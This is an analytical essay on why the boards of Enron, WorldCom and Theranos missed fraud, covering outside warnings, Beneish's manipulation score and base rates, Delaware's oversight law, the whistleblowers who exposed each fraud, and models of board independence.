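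Wall Street analysts whom Chanos invited to his office in early 2001 conceded that there was no way to analyze Enron, but most of them recommended its stock anyway. John Olson, an analyst in Houston, was an exception. He said that "no analyst worth his salt can seriously analyze Enron", according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why John Olson Wasn't Bullish on Enron*. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, quotes a report that recommended the stock but warned that a meaningful forecasting model would become "virtually impossible" to maintain.

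In March 2001 the journalist Bethany McLean asked in *Fortune* whether Enron was overpriced, and pointed out how hard it was to tell where its profits came from. The shares traded at 55 times annual earnings, according to *Enron Corporation*, a later account of the company that cites McLean's article for the figure. Chanos had suggested that she look at Enron, so their warnings should not count as independent.

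None of these people showed that Enron was committing fraud. Chanos thought it was overvalued, which is true of many honest companies. He also looked for overvalued companies for a living, and Congress would not have asked him to testify if he had been wrong. But his evidence is still awkward for Enron's directors, because most of them had to sign the annual filing that made him suspicious. Chanos could only reread the notes he didn't understand, while the directors could have asked Fastow to explain them and then checked his answer with someone else.

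These warnings came after the board had approved LJM, Whitewing and the first Raptors, but they could have prompted the directors to review those decisions. Outsiders could learn much less from published accounts at the other two companies. WorldCom's executives had adjusted the figures that analysts watched most closely, and Theranos, as a private company, did not have to publish accounts.

### The Cornell students and Beneish's score

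In 1998, business students at Cornell University applied a formula for detecting manipulated earnings to Enron's accounts and identified the company as a likely manipulator. They were probably right, since Enron later restated its profits back to 1997. But the stock kept rising for more than two years, so an investor who acted on their warning would have seemed wrong for most of that time.

Daniel Beneish, an accounting professor at Indiana University, devised the formula and published it in *The Detection of Earnings Manipulation* (1999). It combines eight measures from a company's published accounts:

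To calculate the score, multiply each measure by its weight, add up the results and subtract 4.84. Seven of the measures compare this year with last year, so a value of 1 means no change:

| Measure | What it compares | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| DSRI | The amount customers owe, relative to sales | 0.92 |
| SGI | Sales | 0.892 |
| GMI | Last year's gross profit margin divided by this year's, so it rises when margins shrink | 0.528 |
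| AQI | The share of assets that are harder to value, such as goodwill | 0.404 |
| DEPI | The pace of writing off equipment, so it rises when a company slows down | 0.115 |
| SGAI | Selling and administrative costs, relative to sales | −0.172 |
| LVGI | Debt, relative to assets | −0.327 |

The eighth measure, TATA, is income minus cash from operations, divided by total assets, and has a weight of 4.679. A large value means that much of the reported profit has not arrived as cash. A company with a combined score above −1.78 is a suspected manipulator.

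An honest company can fail the test just by growing fast. If none of a company's ratios changed and its income equaled its cash from operations, it would score −2.48 and pass. If its sales then grew by 80% and nothing else changed, it would score −1.77 and fail.

The score is also poorly suited to detecting WorldCom's largest fraud. Treating line costs as assets did not change the gap between income and operating cash, so the ratio of total accruals to total assets (TATA) barely moved. Keeping line costs at 42% of revenue stopped the gross margin index (GMI) from rising. WorldCom's executives made these entries to satisfy analysts, but the entries would also have helped the company avoid being flagged by Beneish's formula.

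In a test on companies that Beneish had not used to build the model, the model missed 50% of the manipulators and wrongly flagged 7.2% of the innocent companies, according to the CFA Institute (2013). How likely a flagged company is to be a manipulator also depends on the base rate, the share of all companies that manipulate their accounts.

### How many companies are committing fraud

Researchers disagree widely about what share of listed companies are frauds. The Kelley School of Business, where Beneish teaches, explains his later work with an example in which about 60 of 10,000 listed companies, or 0.6%, are frauds. Counts like this generally include only detected frauds.

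*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses Andersen's collapse to estimate how many corporate frauds go undetected. If 3% of companies commit frauds that eventually come to light, and only one fraud in three ever does, then 9% of companies are committing fraud. The share that comes to light is hard to determine.

Andersen had audited about a fifth of large listed American companies. After November 2001, its former clients faced new auditors, and journalists and short sellers were looking for another Enron. "How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?" compared these companies with other auditors' clients, counting only frauds that had begun before the extra scrutiny. Suppose fraud was found at 3% of Andersen's former clients and 1% of the other companies. If fraud had been equally common in both groups, ordinary scrutiny was catching at most a third of it. The true share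 would be lower still if some fraud at Andersen's former clients went undetected despite the extra scrutiny.

Dyck and colleagues found that between 29% and 52% of corporate misconduct comes to light in normal times, depending on how misconduct is defined, with a best estimate of 33%. They concluded that 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with a plausible range of 7% to 14%. About 41% misreport their accounts in some way, excluding clerical errors.

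These estimates assume that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies before 2001. Earlier studies support this, finding that Andersen's clients were no more likely to correct their accounts later. If they were more dishonest, the true rate of fraud is lower than estimated. The estimates also count alleged fraud, because companies settled the cases before a court could decide whether anyone had intended to deceive. Some of the data exclude dismissed cases and small settlements, but investors may still have been more willing to sue a former Andersen client than another company with the same accounts.

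### How many flagged companies would be honest

If *b* is the base rate, *d* is the share of manipulators that the score catches and *a* is the share of honest companies that it wrongly flags, then the honest share of flagged companies is

*a*(1 − *b*) / [*a*(1 − *b*) + *db*]

For 10,000 companies, with *d* at 50% and *a* at 7.2%, the two base rates give very different results:

| Base rate | Manipulators flagged | Honest companies flagged | Honest share of flagged companies |
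|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 30 | 716 | 96% |
| 10% | 500 | 648 | 56% |

The Cornell students' result should have raised a careful reader's estimate of the chance that Enron was manipulating its accounts. The estimate should have risen from 0.6% to about 4% using the low rate, or from 10% to 44% using the high rate.

The high rate also casts doubt on the 7.2%. If two frauds in three go undetected, some of the "innocent" companies in Beneish's test were manipulating their accounts and were correctly flagged. If the score catches undetected frauds as often as detected ones, the false alarm rate would be about 4%, and the share of flagged companies that were honest would fall from 56% to 42%. That assumption is generous to the score, since frauds that stay hidden are probably harder to spot.

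Newer models have the same problem. In the Kelley School's example, they catch 42 of the 60 frauds but also flag 3,976 honest companies, so 99% of the companies they flag are honest. Beneish says his own model flagged Enron for Andersen before Enron collapsed. He also says accounting firms' lawyers were reluctant to use such models because they feared lawsuits over companies that the models wrongly flagged.

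Whether a 4% chance of manipulation is worth acting on depends on the consequences of being wrong. Beneish, who had investors in mind, estimated that a manipulator loses about 40% of its value in the quarter when its manipulation is discovered, while an honest company gains about 2% in a quarter. On those figures, an investor should sell if the chance of manipulation is above about 5%. Directors can ask a question on much weaker evidence, because asking takes a few minutes and might be awkward. But they would need much stronger evidence to dismiss an executive.

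The same reasoning applies to the red flags the Senate identified. Investigators reviewed more than 350 boxes of documents knowing that Enron had collapsed, and a similar search at a healthy company of its size would probably find warnings too. Levin said it was fairly common for companies to use complex deals to make their accounts look better, although most did so sparingly. Off-balance-sheet deals are therefore weak evidence in themselves, but Enron's were troubling because of their size.

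The waivers for Fastow are stronger evidence because they were unusual. Suppose, using invented figures, that a signal appears at 5% of fraudulent companies and 0.05% of honest ones. Nearly all fraudulent companies would lack the signal, but even at the low base rate, about three in eight companies that showed it would be fraudulent. Enron's directors had served on many other boards and had never heard of such a waiver, so they could have seen at the time that this one was strange.

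### The legal duty to monitor

Courts also judge boards after the event, and Delaware's have become more demanding about what directors must try to find out. In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), the state's Supreme Court held that directors did not need a system for detecting wrongdoing until they had reason to suspect it. A board whose executives hid everything would have no reason for suspicion, and therefore no duty to look for wrongdoing.

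William Allen, the head of Delaware's Court of Chancery, read that ruling narrowly in *Caremark* (1996). Caremark was a health care company that had paid about $250 million to resolve charges over illegal payments to doctors. Allen wrote that directors must make a good-faith effort to ensure the company has a system for getting important information to them. They would be liable only for a sustained or systematic failure to do so.

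The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors breach their duty if they completely fail to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to oversee it. The court classed this as disloyalty, so directors who do it are not protected by the charter clauses that shield them from damages for carelessness. The directors in that case won because their bank, AmSouth, had a reasonable system for reporting suspicious transactions, even though it had paid $50 million in fines and penalties after failing to report some.

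*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products killed three people. A shareholder alleged that the board had no committee for food safety, no regular discussion of it and no procedure for managers to report problems. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed. Managers had discussed general operations with the board, and government inspectors had visited the plants, but the board still had to make its own effort to monitor food safety, the company's most important risk.

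Of the three companies, only Theranos was subject to Delaware's corporate law, and it closed before *Marchand* was decided, but the test is still useful for comparing the boards. WorldCom had an audit committee, internal auditors and an external auditor, and even a weak system is usually enough for directors to avoid liability. Enron's directors received warnings through its system, so a plaintiff would have had to prove that they knowingly disregarded them. The directors would have replied that Andersen, the company's lawyers and its bankers had all approved the deals.

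Theranos's board would have been the most exposed to liability, since accurate results matter to a blood-testing company as much as food safety does to an ice cream maker. Under *Caremark*, directors can defend themselves by saying they didn't know about a problem only if they had tried to set up a way for such problems to be reported to them. If Theranos's directors heard about accuracy only from Holmes, they could hardly argue that they had tried to monitor it.

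### What would settle the dispute

A blind test could show whether the board papers contained real warnings or only seem to in hindsight. Researchers would disguise the names in board papers from Enron and WorldCom and mix them with papers from similar companies with no known fraud. Experienced directors would spend an hour or two on each set, about as long as a board meeting, and write down what they would question. If Enron's papers troubled them much more than the others, the Senate's criticism would stand. Beresford and colleagues would be right that WorldCom's papers contained no red flags if the directors could not tell those papers from the others.

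The test would have flaws. Many readers would recognize Enron from the waivers alone, and if Dyck and colleagues are right, about 7% of the supposedly honest companies would be committing undetected fraud. The test would also measure only what reached the boards, not what directors could have learned by asking.

The best evidence of what the directors could have known would be records of what they asked and what executives answered. At WorldCom, it would help to know whether the board saw the two slides about closing the revenue gap that the chief operating officer prepared for its June 2001 meeting. At Theranos, complete board minutes and the full depositions might show whether directors ever saw the outside valuation that reportedly used the company's true revenue, and whether anyone asked why it was so low.

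## Who uncovered the three frauds, and how

None of the three boards discovered the fraud at its own company. WorldCom's internal auditors uncovered the fraud there, with help from a new external auditor. Former laboratory staff, a newspaper reporter and federal inspectors exposed Theranos. At Enron, an accountant explained much of the problem to the chairman in August 2001, but the law firm that looked into her complaint saw no need for a full investigation.

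### Cynthia Cooper's audit at WorldCom

WorldCom's internal auditors nearly found the capitalised line costs in 2001. A chart from their audit of capital spending that year showed $2.3 billion under "Corporate", and someone asked by e-mail what kinds of projects this covered. Beresford and colleagues could not establish how the question was answered. In the final version, the auditors put the figure at $174 million and added a footnote that it did "not include Metro Lease Buyout, line costs or Corporate accruals".

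Line costs are an operating expense, so the footnote should have puzzled anyone who knew accounting. But the auditors were studying how the company spent money in the field, and the chart was only background. One employee recalled that the department also did not want to be seen digging in Scott Sullivan's "backyard". This largely explains why internal audit took more than a year to find entries this large, a question that Lyke and Jickling (2002), two analysts working for Congress, raised in *WorldCom*.

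Cynthia Cooper's department at WorldCom had planned a follow-up audit for late 2002 or 2003. At the end of May 2002, it brought the audit forward and widened it to cover some of the accounting. Accounts differ on why. The SEC had sent WorldCom an inquiry in March, and Sullivan had recently screamed at Cooper over a different audit, which may have made her suspicious.

On May 29 Cooper's team asked Sanjeev Sethi, whose group reported capital spending, why the company's internal reports gave different totals. He attributed some of the gap to "prepaid capacity", at about $800 million a quarter, and said he did not understand it, though he knew considerably more than he told them. The auditors had apparently never heard the term. The controller, David Myers, soon e-mailed Cooper to ask what there was to audit, "since we are spending nothing, in relative terms". Yet the company had told analysts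 to expect about $5 billion of capital spending that year.

About a week later, Cooper told Sullivan that her team was trying to explain a $3 billion difference. He said prepaid capacity was line costs that WorldCom had capitalised. He asked her to wait until the third quarter and then audit only the second quarter, because management had things to "clean up" in a restructuring, but Cooper carried on. By the third quarter, Sullivan's planned write-off might have hidden the disguised costs for good.

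Gene Morse, a manager on Cooper's team, got access to the computerised journal entries and quickly found the first suspicious entry because it was such a large, round number. On June 17 Cooper and a colleague went from office to office asking for the documents behind the entries. Betty Vinson, an accountant who had made one of the entries, did not know what it was for and sent them to her superiors. Buford Yates, the director of general accounting, said he had no idea what prepaid capacity was. Myers admitted that he had no support for the entries and said he would not create any.

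By then Cooper had bypassed Sullivan and taken the matter to Max Bobbitt, who chaired the audit committee, and Farrell Malone, the lead partner at KPMG, which had replaced Andersen on May 16. Both encouraged her but wanted more information before informing the full committee. Malone then questioned Myers and Sullivan. When Myers indicated that he would have to create the documentation, Malone replied that he was not interested in fabricated support.

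The audit committee met on June 20. Sullivan argued that WorldCom was matching the costs of its network with the revenue the network would bring in later. Some of the directors who were not accountants found this reasonable, and some thought KPMG did not understand the industry. Sullivan got four days to put his case in writing. On June 24 KPMG rejected his theory, and Andersen withdrew its opinion on the 2001 accounts. WorldCom told the public the next day, 27 days after Cooper's team had first heard of prepaid capacity.

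Cooper had the ledger, which the board had never seen, and she could ask accountants for invoices in person. But the committee meeting suggests that raw records would not have been enough for the directors. Some still found Sullivan convincing after seeing the entries, and they needed an accountant with no stake in WorldCom's past figures to tell them he was wrong.

She also had good timing. Bernard Ebbers had left in April, and managers who ran the network were pressing Sullivan about billions of dollars of "Corporate" spending that they had no control over. Salespeople from Nortel, an equipment maker, had also asked why they were not getting their fair share of WorldCom's reported capital spending, much of which was fictitious. The discovery came very late for investors. Lyke and Jickling note that the shares had already fallen from $64.50 to under $2.

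### Why so many WorldCom employees kept quiet

Before April 2002, as far as Beresford and colleagues could tell, no WorldCom employee had ever brought internal audit a concern about false accounting. One senior manager had never heard of the department. Under company policy, employees were supposed to report misconduct to their manager, human resources or the company's lawyers. The accountants' managers were involved in the fraud, and the lawyers were mostly former MCI staff in Washington. Human resources had received two complaints about unethical accounting. The company did nothing about either, and both employees who complained left soon afterwards.

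Many people were afraid, especially in Mississippi, where WorldCom was one of the largest and best-paying employers. Others dismissed their suspicions. Some who learned about the capitalised line costs assumed that Sullivan, given his reputation, must have found a loophole.

The people who knew the most had usually taken part. In August 2002 an indictment named Vinson and another accountant, Troy Normand, as co-conspirators. After making the first false entry, they could not report the fraud without implicating themselves. At the end of May, as Cooper's audit was starting, Normand told colleagues he was leaving because some of the entries made him uncomfortable. Six members of the finance staff, including Myers and Yates, met to discuss it, and all seemed to share his discomfort. Myers reportedly told them that Sullivan already planned to correct things. None of the six took the matter to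 internal audit, the lawyers or the audit committee.

Silence can be more likely when more people know about a fraud. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose *n* people know about a fraud, each would gain *b* if it ended, and anyone who speaks up loses *c*, which is less than *b*. One speaker is enough, so everyone would prefer that somebody else did it. Speaking and waiting are equally good choices for a witness when *c* equals *b* times the chance that all the others stay silent. If everyone is equally likely to speak, the chance that nobody does is then *c*/*b* raised to the power *n*/(*n* − 1). With *c* at 80% of *b*, that chance is 64% for two witnesses and 79% for twenty.

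Real employees do not calculate like this, and many at WorldCom did not know how many others had noticed. Some probably had more to lose than to gain by speaking, and in the model, such employees never speak. Either way, making it safer to speak does more good than adding witnesses.

### Sherron Watkins's letter and the law firm's review

In the summer of 2001 Sherron Watkins, an accountant and Enron vice president, was working for Andrew Fastow on a list of assets Enron might sell. The Raptors were supposed to cover losses on some of them, but figures from Enron's business units showed that the fall in Enron's share price had left the Raptors unable to pay in full. Watkins told Congress that by August the Raptors owed Enron more than $700 million (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *The Financial Collapse of Enron*, 2002).

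The colleagues Watkins asked spoke openly about Enron's use of its own stock to cover losses in the Raptors. "It was very common knowledge," she testified. They assumed that Enron and Andersen had found a rule that allowed it. Watkins was sure there was no such rule, because a company cannot use its own stock to keep a loss off its income statement. The directors had approved the Raptors' design, but she had the figures for each asset and could see how large the hidden losses were.

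She did not confront Fastow or Jeffrey Skilling, the chief executive, because she expected to lose her job. When Skilling resigned on August 14, she wrote anonymously to Kenneth Lay, the chairman, and eight days later she met him. She urged him to find out who had lost the $700 million, and said the company had a very large problem if its shareholders would have to cover the loss through new stock. Lay answered that the board had seen the Raptor transactions. She said that boards generally saw high-level summaries, and he conceded that she might be right. The head of human resources told her that when Fastow learned what she had done, he wanted to fire her and seize her computer.

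Watkins had asked Lay not to give the inquiry to Vinson & Elkins, a law firm that had worked on some of the deals. Enron gave the firm the inquiry anyway. *Understanding Enron's Transactions II* (Baird and Picker, 2002) reprints the firm's October 15 letter reporting its findings.

The terms of the review explain most of the result. The firm and Enron's general counsel agreed that the review would not second-guess Andersen's accounting, analyze every transaction or become a full-scale inquiry. It would only determine whether Watkins had raised new facts that called for a broader investigation. But her main complaint was that Enron and Andersen had drawn the wrong conclusion from facts they already had, so the review would have found nothing new even if she was completely right.

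The lawyers interviewed nine people at Enron and two Andersen partners, but no former employees or LJM investors. They held second interviews only with Fastow, the two Andersen partners and the chief accounting officer, all of whom had reason to defend the deals. Fastow adamantly denied any promise that LJM would never lose money. Watkins admitted that she had only heard rumors of one.

In their review, the lawyers found that each Raptor had already paid LJM at least as much as LJM had put in, so the supposedly independent investor had little left to lose. Andersen was comfortable with this, and the lawyers accepted its view. They repeated Watkins's question about who would ultimately bear the loss, but put it under the heading "Potential Bad Cosmetics" and treated it as a matter of bad publicity and lawsuits. They advised against a wider investigation.

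The lawyers stated these limits openly to their client, Enron, which had agreed to them. But Watkins, who spoke to them for about three hours, learned of the limits only when she read the letter on a congressional website. A more serious problem was that each party relied on another. An Enron lawyer had asked Watkins how she could be right when two respected firms had approved the deals. Vinson & Elkins relied on Andersen for the accounting, and Andersen pointed out that it had to rely on Enron for the business purpose of some deals and the value of the assets in them.

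### The laboratory workers, the reporter and the inspectors

*Bad Blood*, by the reporter John Carreyrou, is the fullest account of Theranos's collapse. Tyler Shultz, a recent biology graduate, helped check the accuracy of Theranos's tests. In one experiment, the company's Edison device detected 65% of samples known to be positive for syphilis on the first run and 80% on the second, but Theranos reported that the test caught 95%. Shultz also wrote to New York State's laboratory regulators under a false name to describe how Theranos handled proficiency testing, and an official replied that the practice amounted to cheating.

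Erika Cheung, who ran patients' samples, saw machines fail their quality checks and colleagues discard inconvenient readings as outliers. According to the Ninth Circuit, employees took such concerns to Elizabeth Holmes and Ramesh Balwani at the time, but the two dismissed the concerns or blamed something other than the device. Shultz e-mailed Holmes in April 2014, received a contemptuous reply from Balwani and quit. Cheung left at about the same time.

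Both then described the problems over dinner to Shultz's grandfather George, the Theranos director, who did not believe them. This counts against the view that boards mainly need more contact with junior staff, since a director had that contact and trusted Holmes instead. He could not judge a dispute about laboratory methods himself, but he could have shown his grandson's figures to a laboratory scientist with no ties to Theranos.

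Carreyrou got his first tip in early 2015 from a pathologist and blogger who found Holmes's public description of her technology implausible. A former Theranos laboratory director became his most important source, and Shultz and Cheung talked to him as well. Carreyrou also checked Theranos's results without inside access by having his own blood tested at a Walgreens in Arizona and at a competing laboratory. Theranos marked several results as abnormal that the competitor found normal. One person's results prove little, since laboratories differ, but local doctors told him about similar discrepancies.

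After Theranos's lawyers threatened to sue her, Cheung wrote to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the federal agency that oversees laboratories. Its inspectors arrived unannounced in September 2015, a few weeks before Carreyrou's first article. They could demand the laboratory's raw data and knew how to read it. The Ninth Circuit describes quality control failures on both Theranos's Edison and the commercial machines it had modified. Theranos later voided every patient result from the Edison. One patient testified that a Theranos test had wrongly shown that she was HIV positive.

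The power to inspect had not been enough to expose the fraud at Theranos before. According to Carreyrou, a state inspector who visited in 2013 found only minor problems, because Theranos did not show her the room where it kept the Edisons. The federal inspectors had Cheung's letter, so they knew what to look for.

### Who usually detects fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) looked for the same pattern in a larger sample. Their paper, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (*Journal of Finance*, 2010), covers 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. They started from shareholder lawsuits and removed those that judges had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million. They then read about 800 news articles per case to work out who first exposed the problem.

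In 64 of the cases the company itself did so. The other 152 break down as follows, leaving out a few minor groups:

| Who brought the fraud to light | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | About 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| External auditors | 10.5% |
| The SEC | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Shareholders' lawyers | 3% |

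These labels involve some judgment. The researchers credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, rather than Watkins, with uncovering the Enron fraud because they were looking for whoever started the collapse. They checked their choices against share prices, which fell by about 20% on average in the two days around the moment they had picked for each fraud.

Groups that got most of their evidence from inside the company were 15 percentage points more likely to expose a fraud. Weighting the frauds by size eliminated this advantage and raised the journalists' share to 24%. The researchers concluded that the effort of gathering evidence is a barrier mainly in smaller cases; reporters will spend months investigating a fraud as big as the ones at Enron or Theranos.

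Financial rewards mattered more. People who report fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of what it recovers. Such rewards are much more likely in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the health care frauds and 14% of the others. Without a reward, people seem to have more to lose than to gain by speaking up. Among employees who gave their names, 82% said that they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client, compared with about 15% of those whose client's fraud came out some other way.

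The researchers found no sign that the whistleblower protections Congress passed in 2002 had made any difference, but their data end only two years later, in 2004.

### Rewards for reporting since 2010

In 2010 Congress extended rewards to all securities fraud. A person whose original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million can now receive 10% to 30% of the money the SEC collects. In terms of the volunteer's dilemma, the reward offsets some of what a person loses by speaking up, without making it more attractive to wait for someone else to do it.

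The amounts vary widely from year to year. *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (Wang, 2026) gives the figures for fiscal 2023 and 2024, the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives those for 2025, and *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) gives those for 2026.

| Fiscal year | Total awarded | Individual awards | Average |
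|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $600 million | 68 | $8.8 million |
| 2024 | $255 million | 47 | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | $60 million | 48 | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | $158 million | 65 | $2.4 million |

One huge case can account for much of a year's total, so the totals are a poor measure of how much fraud the program uncovers. The number of tips is not much better, because two people sent roughly 12,000 of the about 27,000 tips the SEC received in fiscal 2025, and only 11% of tips concerned companies' disclosures and finances. The SEC turned down 275 award applicants that year.

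The SEC's whistleblower program can pay people who took part in the misconduct they report, though it may give them less, as it did in four cases in 2025. It also reduced eight awards because the whistleblower had waited too long to report. Under these rules, an accountant in Vinson's position at WorldCom would have had some reason to come forward, and to do so after the first false entry.

### The frauds that nobody caught

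Dyck and colleagues conclude that detecting fraud "takes a village", and arithmetic supports them if the observers work independently. If ten independent observers each have a 20% chance of spotting a fraud, the chance that at least one does is 89%, but it stays at 20% if all ten take the chief financial officer's word for it. Enron had many observers, but too many of them relied on one another.

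However, the evidence covers only frauds that came out, and the same researchers later estimated that about two thirds never do. The table of detectors doesn't show how often each group failed to expose a fraud. Employees exposed 17% of these frauds, or about 26 cases, but nobody knows how many employees noticed a fraud and said nothing, as a great many did at WorldCom. The frauds that stay hidden may also be the ones that only two or three people know about, in which case better treatment of whistleblowers would do little to expose them.

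The finding on rewards is more reliable because it compares health care with other industries, and missing cases should distort the figures for both in roughly the same way. That might not be true if health care frauds are unusually hard to hide from employees.

The evidence is weakest on boards because a fraud that a board stops early leaves no lawsuit for researchers to count. Their data therefore cannot show that directors are useless. Most of the 64 cases that companies revealed themselves followed a change of management or a financial crisis, when the people in charge had less reason to protect the old numbers. WorldCom had just been through both when Cooper's team first asked Sethi why the totals did not match. Ebbers had been gone for about a month, and KPMG had been the auditor for 13 days.

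## Whether a more expert or independent board would have done better

After investigating Enron, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations recommended that most outside directors of a listed company have no financial ties to it and that the chair of its audit committee have accounting or financial expertise. Enron already had such a chairman, and most of WorldCom's directors were nominally independent.

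| | Enron | WorldCom | Theranos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Two trained accountants on a six-member audit committee | Experienced executives, but an audit committee with little grasp of the company's finances | Almost none in blood testing, accounting or auditing |
| Independence | Most outside directors had financial ties to the company | About 80% formally independent, many with long ties to Ebbers | Holmes could remove any director |
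| Time | Five regular board meetings a year | Three to five hours a year on the audit committee | Little public evidence |
| Power to dismiss the chief executive | Yes, but never used it | Yes, and used it in April 2002 | Only in theory |

### What expertise and independence achieved

Enron's directors could follow complicated finance. In April 2001 Herbert Winokur, who chaired the finance committee, asked for a chart of how many Enron shares the Raptors might require. If the share price fell from about $60 to $40 and the Raptors' own assets became worthless, they would require about 35 million shares, worth $1.4 billion at the lower price. A real hedge would have left Enron with no such liability. Winokur asked a good question and got a usable answer, but the board let the Raptors continue.

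On October 8, 2001, Enron's officers told the board that ending the Raptors would cost about $800 million and that an anonymous employee had raised concerns. No director asked who the employee was, and most left the meeting thinking the company was still on track. But nobody told them that the employee's letter was about the Raptors, or that shareholders' equity would fall by $1.2 billion. Most of them learned that from the *Wall Street Journal*. Still, a third accountant on the audit committee would probably not have made much difference to directors who reacted this calmly to an $800 million loss.

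Experts who testified before the Senate subcommittee put more weight on directors' financial ties to Enron. The company paid its directors about $350,000 each in 2000, compared with an average of about $139,000 at the 200 largest companies. One director, John Urquhart, received another $493,914 for consulting. Enron and its chairman, Kenneth Lay, had given nearly $600,000 in five years to a cancer center that two directors had run. Charles Elson, the governance expert, told the senators that directors who receive consulting fees may fear losing those fees if they object too strongly.

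Financial ties plausibly weakened the Enron board's oversight, but the subcommittee's list of those ties does not include three of the directors, Robert Jaedicke, John Duncan and Norman Blake. The board's votes were nearly always unanimous, and directors could recall only two with any dissent in many years. If the ties had been the main problem, the directors without them should have objected more often.

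WorldCom's board looked better on the usual measures. Breeden thought at least 80% of its directors would have met the independence standards of 2003, and WorldCom was one of the few large American companies with a chairman who was not also chief executive. The chairman, Bert Roberts, had run MCI and knew the industry well, but he said little at meetings. WorldCom paid him more than $1 million a year. Some of the formally independent directors owed most of their wealth to Bernard Ebbers, who had bought their companies. Breeden concluded that "backbone" and "fortitude" may matter more than anything on a list of qualifications.

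The few WorldCom directors who disagreed with Ebbers did so ineffectively. The board approved the $6 billion purchase of Intermedia, another carrier, in a 35-minute meeting, and some directors had less than two hours' notice, according to the newspaper report *Picture emerges of silence that crippled WorldCom*. Stiles Kellett opposed the purchase but told Ebbers so by telephone instead of raising it with the board. Beresford and colleagues found that Judith Areen, a member of the audit committee, threatened to resign in January 2002 because she thought Ebbers was the wrong person to lead the company. He asked her to stay until the annual meeting, and she agreed.

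The directors forced Ebbers out three months later because they were worried about the company's debts. They knew nothing of the fraud, and they gave him $1.5 million a year for life. A board that doesn't know what an executive has done can dismiss him too late or for the wrong reason.

### Why the better-informed side usually decides

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. In its model, real authority goes to whoever has the information, so a board can have the right to decide everything but decide very little in practice.

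A board and a manager are looking for a project. With probability *E*, the board learns what every project is worth and picks the best one for shareholders, which brings in *B*. With probability *e*, the manager learns the same thing. If only the manager knows, the board approves whatever he proposes, because choosing blindly would probably be worse. His favorite project is worth *αB* to shareholders on average, where *α* is a number up to 1 that measures how closely his interests match theirs. Leaving out the cost of the board's time, shareholders can expect to gain

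*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *α* × *B*

Suppose *B* is $100 million and *α* is 0.6. The board has a 10% chance of being informed and the manager has a 90% chance. The board makes its own choice 10% of the time and rubber-stamps the manager's choice 81% of the time. In the remaining 9% of cases, neither knows enough to propose anything. Shareholders gain $58.6 million on average.

If the board spent more time on the company and raised its own chance of being informed to 50%, the gain would be $77 million, assuming the manager worked as hard as before. But he has less reason to investigate projects if the board will often overrule him. If his chance of being informed fell to 50%, the gain would be only $65 million. The board's extra time still helps in this example, but only about a third as much as it would if the manager's effort stayed the same.

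In Aghion and Tirole's model, closer checking reduces a manager's initiative when the two sides honestly disagree about what the company should do. They point out that when both sides know in advance which actions are wrong, as with embezzlement, closer checking makes the manager behave better. WorldCom's directors could therefore have had good reasons to leave strategy to Ebbers, but those reasons did not justify spending so little time on the accounts.

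An uninformed board still has some power. If some proposals would lose money and the manager can prove which ones, the board can refuse to approve anything until he does. Directors must be able to verify the evidence, so a confident presentation is not enough. Even without understanding immunochemistry, Theranos's directors could have refused to approve Elizabeth Holmes's supervoting shares until they saw the comparison with approved machines that James Mattis had wanted in 2013.

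### Why a chief executive may tell a tougher board less

More independence may leave a board with less information. Adams and Ferreira (2005), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, a working paper published in its final form in 2007, start from the fact that an American board both advises the chief executive and monitors him. If he shares what he knows, he gets better advice, but he also makes it easier for the board to overrule him. He shares it when

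*A* ≥ *p* × *L*

*A* is the value to the chief executive of the better advice he gets by sharing information with the board, *p* is how much sharing raises the chance that the board overrules him, and *L* is his net loss if it does. Independent directors find it easier to oppose him, so *p* rises with the board's independence.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the CEO gains 10 (*A*) from sharing information with the board and loses 50 (*L*) if it overrules him. With a fully independent board, sharing raises the chance of being overruled by 40 percentage points, so his expected loss is 20 and he keeps quiet. With a board half as independent, the chance rises by only 20 points. His expected loss then equals his gain of 10, and he is just willing to share. Shareholders may therefore do better with the friendlier board. If his information isn't worth the loss of independence, they should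 choose the independent board and accept his silence.

This argument is reasonable for executives with ordinary secrets, such as a disappointing product, but it doesn't work for one who is hiding a crime. If his loss from being found out is 10,000 instead of 50, he will share information with the board only if doing so raises the risk of discovery by no more than a tenth of a percentage point. The board would have to be 400 times less independent than the toughest one, and no real board is that friendly. WorldCom's directors were about as friendly as directors get, and they heard nothing about the capitalised line costs. Enron's executives told their board a good deal, but mostly because they needed it to approve the waivers and the deals.

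In a newer model, shareholders choose how friendly a board is when they pick directors. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Biased Boards* (2024) explains that a board full of the chief executive's friends tends to be friendly, while lenders, academics and former regulators tend to be aggressive because they care about their reputations. In the full paper, *Biased Boards*, the chief executive reports honestly as long as his interests are close enough to the board's. If they diverge past a certain point, his reports become worthless unless the board can commit beforehand to how it will respond.

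Enron's directors are hard to classify this way. Its audit committee included Wendy Gramm, a former head of the federal agency that regulates commodity futures, and Jaedicke, a former dean of Stanford's business school. The former secretaries of state on Theranos's board also had reputations to protect. Such directors may be tougher overseers when they suspect a problem, but until then they may simply enjoy being associated with a famous company.

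### What studies of boards and fraud found

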